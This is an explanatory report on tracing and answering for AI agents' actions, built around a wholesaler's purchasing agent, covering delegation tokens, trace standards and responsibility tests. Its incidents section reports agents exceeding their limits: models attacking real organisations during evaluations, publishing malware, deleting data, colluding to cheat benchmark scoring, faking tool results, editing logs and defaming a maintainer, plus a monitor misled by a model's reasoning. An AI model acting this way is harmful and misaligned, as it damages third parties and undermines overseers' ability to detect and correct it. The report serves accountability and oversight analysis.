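*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes several building blocks for tracing an effect back to an operation. SPIFFE is a standard that gives each running program a cryptographic identity. Decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard, let an agent prove its identity without a central registry. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations find each other and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its capabilities and how others should authenticate to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that delegation through A2A still lacks accountability records that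 anyone can verify cryptographically. The wholesaler might learn from an Agent Card that it is dealing with a supplier's ordering agent, but it would not learn who authorised that agent to accept a particular order.

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points out that giving every agent all of the user's permissions grants too much authority, while limiting each to its own permissions may prevent it from finishing the task. A better rule is that authority can shrink but never grow as it passes down the chain. If Pₖ is the set of actions permitted to the agent at step k, then Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ Pₖ. The manager may edit supplier records, place orders and send emails. The purchasing agent receives all three permissions for this task, and the sub-agent receives only permission to email the listed suppliers until six o'clock.

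Some proposed credentials both enforce this rule and record the chain of delegation. Tallam describes a design by Sunil Prakash in which each agent that delegates adds a restriction to a token and cannot remove earlier ones. A supplier's system could read from the token who had delegated what. In Prakash's tests, as Tallam reports them, checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds and the design rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Checking tokens is therefore unlikely to be too slow, but the design works across companies only if they all accept the same kind of token.

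Withdrawing authority also has to keep pace with the agents' speed. If a token lasts for a fixed time, an agent can take roughly v × T more actions after someone withdraws its permission, where v is its speed and T is the token's remaining life. An agent that makes two calls a second could make 7,200 more calls on a token with an hour left. Tallam cites work by Vladyslav Parakhin that limits the number of uses instead. A token good for 50 calls allows at most 50 more, however quickly the agent works. The limit has to suit the task, since 50 calls would not get the purchasing agent through 10,000 records unless it could renew the token.

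The standards are at different stages:

| Standard or proposal | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Context | Links the steps of one request | W3C Recommendation since 2020, with an updated edition in November 2021 |
| Trace Context Level 2 | Revises the header | Candidate Recommendation in August 2025 |
| Baggage | Carries extra properties with a request | Candidate Recommendation in August 2025 |
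| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Name the steps and fields in agent traces | In development in May 2026; since moved to a separate repository |
| PROV | Describes where data came from | W3C Recommendation since 2013 |
| Decentralised identifiers | Prove identity without a central registry | W3C standard |
| SPIFFE | Identifies running programs | Established open standard |
| A2A | Lets agents find each other and delegate | Open protocol, published in April 2025 |
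| Delegation tokens for agents | Carry limited authority along a chain | Several competing proposals in May 2026 |

The wholesaler can therefore use finished standards to build most of the trail inside its own systems. The unfinished standards mainly deal with agents that delegate to each other, especially across companies.

### Recording why an action was allowed

A log can show that an agent changed record 4471 without showing why the system allowed the change. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that this gap is common because agent systems log effects, such as calls and data changes, but keep the reasons for permitting them in prompts and working memory that they discard when the task ends.

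For the change to record 4471, the missing entry might read: "Permitted at 14:05 under supplier rule 12, version 3, which lets the agent edit supplier records when a purchasing manager asks. Spending limit not applicable. Second approval not required." An investigator would learn from this that the agent had followed its rules and that the rules let it change bank details without a second check. With only the action log, the investigator would suspect a faulty agent, and the company might replace the agent and leave the rule in place.

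The program that enforces the rule should write this entry. Solozobov notes that a language model can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its output, so the model's account is weak evidence. He wants companies to keep a structured record of the task, the limits on it and the checks that ran, but does not ask them to keep the model's private reasoning.

Ordinary faults can make an authorisation record false, even with no attacker involved. Tallam reports a case from a company's AI platform in which users entered a shared workspace that was supposed to restrict what they could reach. The step that applied the restriction sometimes failed, but the system still reported success. Users carried on without the restriction, and the audit record showed a delegation that had not happened. The engineers fixed this by refusing entry whenever the step failed. Tallam, who works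 for the vendor Kamiwaza AI, describes three such cases from a single platform and accepts that they do not prove the paper's general model.

Tallam also asks for a record that an outside reviewer can understand without rerunning the workflow or consulting current permissions. The record therefore has to include the rule as it stood at the time, because the wholesaler may have rewritten rule 12 by Monday. It also has to include refused access requests. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks several agents to summarise a company's liabilities, but the agents can't read a restricted memo about one of those liabilities. A log of only the successful reads would make their summary look complete.

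Solozobov rates four types of decision system on six kinds of evidence, such as the logic of a decision and its context. Without extra recording, systems that follow fixed rules produce five of the six, and groups of agents built on large language models produce none. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, and he excludes simple agents with tightly limited tools. The wholesaler can have more evidence than this if it adds records, although Solozobov expects some of a model's reasoning to remain inaccessible.

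A complete log of an agent's actions can still contain factual errors. If the agent misreads the account number in a supplier's letter, the log will contain the wrong number, and that entry will look just like the correct ones. To detect the error, someone has to compare the log with the letter.

### Where the trail breaks

One weak point is shared service accounts, which are logins used by programs rather than people. If the purchasing agent, a stock-control program and a nightly script all use the same account, the database records the same name for all their changes. Giving each program its own account shows which program made a change, but not whether it came from the agent's Tuesday run or its Wednesday run, so the company still needs operation identifiers. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an estimate that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Administrators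 who already manage that many accounts may be reluctant to create more.

Some systems drop the identifier. Under Trace Context, a system that receives no traceparent header creates a new trace-id, so the second half of a broken trail can look like a complete trace. W3C also allows services to restart a trace deliberately for privacy, and suggests they might limit this to certain requests to or from external services. The format covers web requests, so files and message queues need another way to carry the identifier. The W3C group once planned versions for other protocols but dropped them from its 2025 charter, where it also acknowledges that traces "are often broken".

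Companies also discard traces on purpose to save money. A busy system may keep one in 100, which is enough to find slow software but would lose the details of 99% of changes to supplier records. The wholesaler could sample harmless reads and still record every write, payment and message.

Outside providers create another gap. The wholesaler can log what it sends to a commercial model and what comes back, but Solozobov notes that it cannot make the provider reveal what happened in between. This matters more if the provider's system calls other agents or tools.

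People can lose the identifier when they copy data by hand. If a colleague pastes the new supplier details into a spreadsheet, no software passes OP-317 along. Printing the reference in a visible column helps, unless someone deletes the column. Asking the people who normally use the data may turn up more copies than searching the logs.

Strangers who download the catalogue are even harder to trace, because the time and network address in a server log do not reliably identify a person. A version number inside the file would help the wholesaler recognise its prices if they appear elsewhere. The wholesaler could also require partners to log in and give each one a copy with its own mark, though retyping the prices would remove it.

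A small chance of losing the identifier at each hand-off adds up over a long route. If each hand-off keeps the identifier with probability p, independently of the others, it survives n hand-offs with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, it survives five hand-offs about 59% of the time and ten about 35% of the time. With p = 0.99, it survives five about 95% of the time. If an operation has ten effects, each at the end of its own five-step route with p = 0.9, the chance of an unbroken trail to all ten is about 0.5%.

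The 0.9 is an illustration rather than a measured rate, and independence is a poor assumption for most software. A payment system that ignores the operation identifier will ignore it for all 10,000 records. This makes a failure larger but easier to find, because the wholesaler can send one test record with an identifier along each route and see where the identifier disappears. People lose identifiers more irregularly, and a single test will not reveal those losses.

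An effect can sometimes be traced to an operation even when the trail is broken. Without OP-317, the accountant could look for payments to account numbers that changed on Tuesday afternoon. This works because an account number is distinctive, whereas a price of £4.99 could have come from many sources. Matching takes longer and produces some false links, but it is possible in cases like this one, so Solozobov goes too far for such cases in claiming that responsibility cannot be attributed among several agents without a tracing protocol.

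### Contact and cause

A trace shows that the payment used a record that OP-317 had changed. To show that the operation caused an outcome, the wholesaler must also compare what happened with what would have happened without the operation. The effect is the difference between the two. The wholesaler can observe only the first, so it has to infer the second.

The inference is easy for record 4471 because the payment system is ordinary software. Given version 6, it would have paid the account ending 15, which was correct. But if the supplier had closed that account a week earlier, the payment would have failed without the agent, and the supplier would still have gone unpaid on Friday. In that case, the agent's change would have caused the £6,200 to go to a stranger, but it would not have caused the supplier to be paid late. The logs would be identical in both cases, so tracing could not distinguish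 them.

Sales, prices and other people's decisions are harder to assess. Suppose sales rose by 12% at partners that loaded the new catalogue and by 9% at similar partners that kept the old one. The trace connects the new catalogue to all the sales in the first group, but the comparison suggests that the catalogue accounts for only about three percentage points of the growth. Even this estimate assumes that sales in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and partners that update their catalogues promptly may be better run.

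Sometimes the comparison can't be made. Solozobov gives the example of hiring, where an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. If a supplier says that it turned away another customer because of the agent's email, the wholesaler can ask for correspondence from before the email arrived, but it may never know what the supplier would have done without it. Rerunning the agent doesn't settle such questions, because a language model may act differently the second time. Twenty reruns could show how often the agent enters a wrong number, which helps in judging the agent but doesn't explain what happened in the original run.

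An operation can also have effects that leave no trace. If the agent was supposed to update record 4472 and skipped it, the supplier's next payment may fail, yet no log entry will link OP-317 to that record. To find omissions, the wholesaler needs a list of what the operation was meant to do, to compare with what the agent did. Effects can also spread by word of mouth, as when a supplier tells a competitor about the large order.

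Contact is still a sensible place to start, because it narrows thousands of possible effects to a list that people can examine. Later sections take up the separate question of whether the wholesaler should answer for the effects on that list.

### The privacy and storage costs of long traces

The information that makes a trace useful can also make it intrusive. A full record of the purchasing operation could include the manager's messages, suppliers' bank details and the contents of their letters. OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and replies by default, and OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, says they often contain personal information. A company that keeps the default will know that the agent called a model at 14:04 but not what the prompt or reply contained, so it may be unable to tell whether the manager or the agent introduced a mistake.

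Identifiers carry a smaller risk. W3C forbids personal information in trace headers and notes that a service receiving several requests with the same trace-id can tell they belong together. The wholesaler can limit this risk by sending outsiders a separate random reference and keeping a private list that matches it to OP-317, as it already does with the bank's payment reference.

Full records also grow quickly, because each call to a model normally includes the history so far. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The inputs total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is 80 megabytes for one workflow. Storing each step's text once and recording which calls used it would take less than one megabyte. It would also leave fewer copies of any personal information to find when somebody asks the company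 to delete it.

The company also has to keep its logs long enough to use them together. If the payment system keeps its entries for years but the agent platform deletes its own after 30 days, the company may trace a payment to OP-317 and find no further records. One solution is to keep a small index for as long as effects may still come to light. The index would record the operation identifier, who made the request, the rule that allowed each action and the records that changed. The company can then delete prompts and message texts much sooner, except those needed for an open investigation. The law sets some minimum retention periods, which a later section covers, but a standing order may run for longer.

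## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show?

The wholesaler learned of its mistake because an unpaid supplier phoned. In several of the best-documented incidents of 2026, the affected organisations did not know what the agents had done, so they could not alert anyone. Most of these incidents happened while AI developers were testing or training their own models, often with safeguards turned off, so they are extreme cases. They are still useful because the developers published dated accounts, which let a reader compare what each company thought its operation covered with what the agents affected, and see who noticed, how long that took and who cleaned up.

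### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can attack computer systems. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from a practice machine. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the environment for some of them. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment did have internet access.

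Anthropic took its cyber evaluations to be a closed exercise. On 21 July its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began checking its own records for something similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had identified the three incidents by 24 July and sent out notifications on 27 July. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had detected anything.

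In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which happened to share the fictional target's name. It took credentials from the company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry where most people get Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The model had not chosen any of them. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

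Like the wholesaler's catalogue, the package spread through strangers' downloads. It also gave the operation a new target while the agent was still working, so a downstream effect led to further actions. Removing the package from PyPI stopped new downloads but did not affect the credentials it had already collected.

The sixth run involved an internal research model, which scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic counts three affected organisations, including that company but not the owners of the other scanned targets. This is reasonable if the scan did not affect their systems, but Anthropic decided which effects to count without those owners taking part.

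### What Anthropic corrected

In September, Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment that reported a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Its session ended only when it had used up its token budget, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The July review had missed this run because the AI agent used to search for relevant records overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

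Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic also revised several details of its first account.

| Point | Account of 30 July | Account of September |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Three incidents, six runs | Four incidents, seven runs |
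| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | The model took credentials and reached a database | The model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| The 15 systems that ran the package | One belonged to a security company | All 15 probably belonged to security companies testing new packages in isolation |
| The research model that stopped | A possible sign that newer models behave better | Possibly luck, since the model carried on in most reruns |
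| Cause | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model | The models also showed biased reasoning and recklessness |

The deleted records matter most to the question of what remains after an operation ends. Anthropic can destroy its copy of stolen data and warn the company about stolen passwords, but only the company can restore its own database, and only if it has a backup. The correction about the 15 systems suggests that less harm remains, because a machine built to run untrusted software should suffer less from a malicious package than an office computer would. However, one of these machines still leaked its owner's credentials.

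The assessment also gives reasons not to rely on a model's own account of where it was working. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the incident one at a time, they classed 79% as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the system as real for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning to catch reckless behaviour, and it would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning too. A company that reviewed only the explanations the agent gave would have concluded that the agent's actions had affected nothing outside the exercise.

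Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection and monitored the runs as they happened. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and by September it had notified everyone affected. In July it disputed the comparison with OpenAI, arguing that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had broken through a closed one. METR has signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, but for now the evidence comes from Anthropic.

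Organisations other than a model's developer sometimes test it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute, which was the deployer in the terms used here, had deliberately given the model internet access.

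### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI treated each run as a separate operation, with one agent working alone in an isolated environment. But the agents discovered that they could use the shared service that supplied their software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some suspected that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, held the answers to their tasks.

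According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) had already reported that they also used four accounts on four other services, one to store data and another to relay traffic. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that some agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Other people may still have copies of that dataset.

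Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate unusual activity, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. It took nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it to OpenAI's agents, and each company held part of the evidence.

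Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of the problem and failed to act on them. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had rebuilt their message board and regained internet access.

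The repair in early July covered only the damaged service. It did not address the models that had damaged the service or the habit of leaving messages, which had begun during training in May. Each alert was small enough to settle separately. Only the records of many runs, taken together, showed that the agents were cooperating, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know this.

Cleaning up took longer than stopping the evaluation. Hugging Face secured its own systems and replaced its credentials. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. It also arranged to preserve and then remove files that the agents had left in someone else's public storage account. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, but six days later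 they found another version still in use. A company that relied on the first report to close the operation would have left part of it running.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It accepts that the models' actions were misaligned with their tasks and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

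### What the outside review covered

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, so that they could cheat without losing marks.

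Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to analyse only 7 to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network after 13 July. Greenblatt says that the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's investigation were also outside the scope. The figure of 1,200 agents therefore covers only that week, and the reviewers could not confirm that the list of affected organisations is complete. However, they read about 1,300 transcripts, took no payment from OpenAI, and reported findings unfavourable to the company.

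In more than 96 of the transcripts, the agent deliberately caused a false tool result to appear, which matters for tracing because the record of what a command did was wrong. The examples were tests and easy to notice. Agents also edited some of the logs they could reach, but the reviewers did not see any agent alter the records from which the transcripts came. The wholesaler's trail is safe only where the purchasing agent has no write permission.

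### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medical care gained access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence that the agent had reached individuals' Medicare information, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

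OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the *Guardian*, *TechCrunch* and OpenAI's own statement, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. The activity therefore went unnoticed for about eight weeks, and OpenAI took nearly four more to tell the government.

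The notice was an email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, on 15 September, and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. A notice can reach the right organisation days before it reaches someone who can act on it.

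OpenAI says it had wanted to give the agencies a full account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Albanese called the delay and the method unacceptable. He also said a review would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the access. Australian agencies took on the task of finding out what the agent had reached.

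Anthropic made the opposite choice in July, notifying the affected organisations three days after it identified the incidents. It later had to correct its account of what the models had done and why, and says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. The early notice did less harm, since an organisation with an incomplete warning can at least change its passwords and check its logs.

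### Two ordinary deployments

The incidents described so far arose in testing or training, or were found in reviews of that work. Two others involved agents doing ordinary work. PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database, and the backups stored with it, while working on a routine task in a test environment. The deletion took seconds. Crane knew almost at once, and so did his customers, who lost access to current bookings. The company worked to reconstruct the bookings from other records, and its hosting provider, Railway, later recovered the data. Crane put much of the blame on the agent's supplier and on Railway, whose system had accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation.

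In February an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. He found the post quickly but could not find the person who ran the agent, so he had nobody to ask for a correction. The agent later posted an apology, but the original accusation had already spread, and Shambaugh had to publish his own account to answer it.

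In both cases the people affected could easily see the effect. Most users in the damaged-file reports described earlier also noticed the harm immediately. The hard part for PocketOS was recovery, and for Shambaugh it was finding someone responsible. A company that prepared only for hidden break-ins would be poorly equipped for either.

### Who noticed, and who held the evidence

| Incident | What the deployer took the operation to be | Who noticed first | Time until someone linked it to the agent | Who cleaned up |
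|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | A closed exercise | Anthropic, in a review | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic and the organisations it reached; PyPI removed the package |
| Anthropic, January | A closed exercise | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About seven months | Not disclosed |
| Hugging Face, July | Separate, isolated test runs | Hugging Face | Nine days | Both companies |
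| Medicare, June | Research on medical spending | OpenAI, in a review | About eight weeks | Australian agencies and OpenAI, which are still investigating |
| PocketOS, April | A routine coding task | PocketOS | Almost none | PocketOS and Railway |
| matplotlib, February | A contribution to a shared project | The maintainer | Almost none, but the operator was unknown | Mainly the maintainer |

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the first Anthropic incidents with the Hugging Face case and observed that the party that caused the harm held the main record of what had happened, but examined that record only after an outside event prompted it to. The same was true of the later incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its first three incidents, preparations for METR's review led it to find the fourth, and the Hugging Face investigation led OpenAI to find the Medicare portal incident.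 In each case the records had existed for weeks or months before anyone checked them for incidents.

The firm's claim that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves is true of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July, but not of Hugging Face, which had detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. However, Hugging Face's logs could show only what the agents did on its own systems. OpenAI's records showed why the agents had entered those systems and where else they had been.

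This arrangement gives the deployer an uncomfortable amount of control over whether to search, which records to include, what counts as an incident and when to tell anyone. Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies write a duty of notice into their contracts with AI suppliers, even for incidents that begin in a supplier's own test environment. That would help the wholesaler's business partners but not the owners of the 15 systems that ran the package, because they had no contract with Anthropic. The firm also warns that logs are not enough without alerts, regular reviews or a defined event that prompts someone to read them. For the wholesaler, one supplier's report of a wrong payment could be such an event.

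### How often does this happen?

These incidents do not show how often models behave this way. Anthropic's first review found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search found seven in about 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search included many tasks with no attack in them and many runs with no internet access. The first set contained runs that could have reached the internet, but it came from a search that Anthropic later found to be incomplete. Four of the six runs were also repetitions of a single exercise, so they are not independent evidence.

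The test conditions make the figures even harder to apply to a company like the wholesaler. In the exercises, models were told to attack something, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Both companies were testing their own products, and the tests concerned break-ins. They didn't measure how often an agent with ordinary permissions enters a wrong account number or sends a mistaken email.

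A company reports only the incidents it finds and chooses to disclose. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. Several news reports of one incident also don't count as separate evidence when they rely on the same source. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported Anthropic's first three incidents for the Associated Press, but the details came from Anthropic's post. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will also appear to have more incidents than one that never looks. The shortage of reports from ordinary businesses may mean that their agents cause few such incidents, or that few businesses keep and read the records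 that would reveal one.

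## Which effects should an organisation answer for?

Few people would dispute that OpenAI had to answer for what its agents did on Hugging Face's servers. Ordinary business effects are harder to judge, because they usually depend on other people's decisions too. Writers on law, ethics and AI policy use at least five tests. An organisation might answer for an effect because it authorised the action, can still control or correct the effect, made choices that foreseeably led to it, created the risk and took the benefit, or is the agent's identifiable owner.

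### Four effects of one afternoon's work

The tests give different results for some cases from the purchasing agent's work. In one, £6,200 went to a stranger because the bank detail in record 4471 was wrong. In another, the agent placed an unwanted standing order for boxes. The manager had allowed it to place orders, but she had only asked it to update the supplier data.

An error can also lead a partner to make a bad decision. The published catalogue lists a case of paper cups at £4.99 instead of the correct £5.99. A partner firm bases its own prices on the lower figure, signs a year's contract to supply a chain of cafés, and loses money on every case.

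The last effect comes from the combined actions of many firms. Suppose 50 wholesalers run similar agents that all prefer suppliers who deliver within five days. The agents move their orders to the same few suppliers in the same week, and those suppliers run short. The price of packaging then rises by 10% across the region, although nobody planned this and no agent made a mistake.

### Authorisation

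The authorisation test rests on the idea that people answer for what they deliberately set in motion. Under this test, an organisation can know its responsibilities in advance by reading the permissions it has granted, and it is not held to decisions it never made. The test is strongest if it covers the whole scope of a permission, because otherwise an organisation could avoid responsibility by never approving specific actions. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency*, people and organisations remain responsible for the objectives they set and the permissions they grant. An essay in Undark (2026) calls for an "answerability chain", a traceable path from an agent's action back to the person who authorised it.

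The difficulty is that one action fits several descriptions. The manager authorised the agent to update record 4471 but not to redirect the supplier's money to a stranger, and a single edit did both. The wholesaler answers for any mistake in permitted work if the edit is judged as a record update, but for almost no mistakes if it is judged as a redirected payment, because companies seldom authorise errors.

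The test also covers too little when agents exceed their permissions. Nobody at Anthropic authorised an attack on real companies, but the attacks resulted from exercises that Anthropic ran. If unauthorised acts never counted, a company could write strict permissions, do nothing to enforce them, and answer for very little. In other cases the test covers too much. The manager's permission to buy boxes is a weak reason to hold her company responsible for packaging prices across a region.

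### Control

Under the control test, an organisation answers for the effects it can still change. Ordering someone to do the impossible is pointless, and the party that can stop a harm most easily is usually the one that should. A stricter version of the test also requires knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time.

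The wholesaler should clearly answer for the standing order, which it can cancel in minutes. It can also correct record 4471 and withdraw the catalogue file. But it cannot take £6,200 out of a stranger's account or release the partner from its contract, and changing its own ordering rule would barely affect the price of packaging.

The test is therefore a good guide to who should act now, but it does not reliably show who should answer for the effects. Under the test, an organisation would not answer for irreversible effects, which are often the worst, and would stop answering for an email seconds after sending it. Applying the test can also identify the wrong party. PyPI removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, but being able to remove it did not make PyPI answerable for the attack.

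interface, a European policy think tank, uses the test to move responsibility upstream. It argues that as agents become more autonomous and users lose control, responsibility should shift to developers and others best placed to prevent harm. Its model is the UK's law on automated vehicles, which shifts liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle is autonomous enough. This is persuasive if the user can do little more than press a button. The wholesaler could not retrain the model, but it did choose supplier rule 12, which let the agent change bank details without a second approval.

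### Foreseeability and Hilbert's layers

Under the foreseeability test, an organisation answers for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have expected from its choices. The test is attractive because it holds people only to risks they could have considered when they chose. They must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not the particular instance. If an agent misreads one account number in 5,000, anyone can predict about two wrong numbers in an update of 10,000 records, even though nobody can predict which records will be wrong. The wholesaler therefore answers for the wrong bank detail even though the specific mistake surprised everyone.

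In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) builds a fuller theory of responsibility on intention and foreseeability. He argues that people's choices shape a machine-learning system at every stage, starting with its objective function, the goal that training optimises, so an output that no single person chose is the combined result of many people's choices. He sorts these choices into five layers.

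| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses in the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training rewards | The model's developer and its investors |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | The model's developer |
| 2. Deployment | Instructions, safeguards and audience | The vendor of the agent software, and the wholesaler through rule 12 |
| 3. Use | The particular request | The purchasing manager |
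| 4. Continuing care | Whether to watch for harm and respond to it | The wholesaler |

At each layer, Hilbert asks three questions: whether the choice was the party's own conduct (attribution), whether it contributed to the harm and that kind of harm was foreseeable (causation), and how large the party's share should be (apportionment). A party's share grows with how specifically it intended the output and how much it knew, or should have known, about the risk.

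He illustrates the grading with dice. Someone who makes a one-sided die knows exactly what it will roll. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the range of results without choosing any particular one. If the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the maker cannot say when that will happen but knows that it can, and a clear warning may move responsibility to whoever keeps rolling. (Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01%, which is right for one chosen number. For a run of any number it is 1/6⁴, or about 0.08%.)

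A notice in the catalogue asking partners to confirm prices before signing contracts would work the same way. It would move some responsibility to a partner that ignored it, but only if the notice reached the person who sets the partner's prices and somebody at the wholesaler answered the phone.

Hilbert holds that the chain of human choices weakens but never breaks, unless a future system could replace every goal that people had given it. This is a good reply to a company that blames its software, but it does not show where responsibility ends, because an unbroken chain runs from the model's developer to every shop that paid more for boxes. Deciding how strong each link is also takes judgement. Training a model to predict text is a deliberate choice, yet it explains very little about a wrong digit in one record. Hilbert accepts that each company's share of responsibility is hard to prove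 when several companies supply one system. Most of his legal material concerns American lawsuits against technology companies, and he discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms.

Foreseeability also depends on how a loss is described, since almost any loss is foreseeable in general terms ("someone may rely on a wrong price") and almost none is foreseeable in detail. A test that counted only what an organisation actually foresaw would reward it for not looking for risks, so most versions also count what it should have known. Philosophy News points out that people already know chatbots invent facts and AI systems struggle in unfamiliar conditions, and concludes that businesses have a duty to anticipate, monitor and respond to such failures.

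The wholesaler could hardly have foreseen the price rise in the first quarter, because it did not know what other firms' agents were doing. Once a trade magazine has reported the pattern, the wholesaler can foresee such a rise. Foresight would be easier in a case Hilbert mentions, in which shared pricing software allegedly coordinated rents much as a cartel would. A landlord who joins such a scheme at least knows that other landlords use the same tool.

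### Risk and benefit

A company that uses agents saves time and wages, while part of the risk falls on people who gain nothing. Under the risk-and-benefit test, the company answers for the resulting harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* illustrates this with a tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner is responsible, however well they trained or guarded it. Companies that store toxic chemicals or run nuclear power plants already work under this standard.

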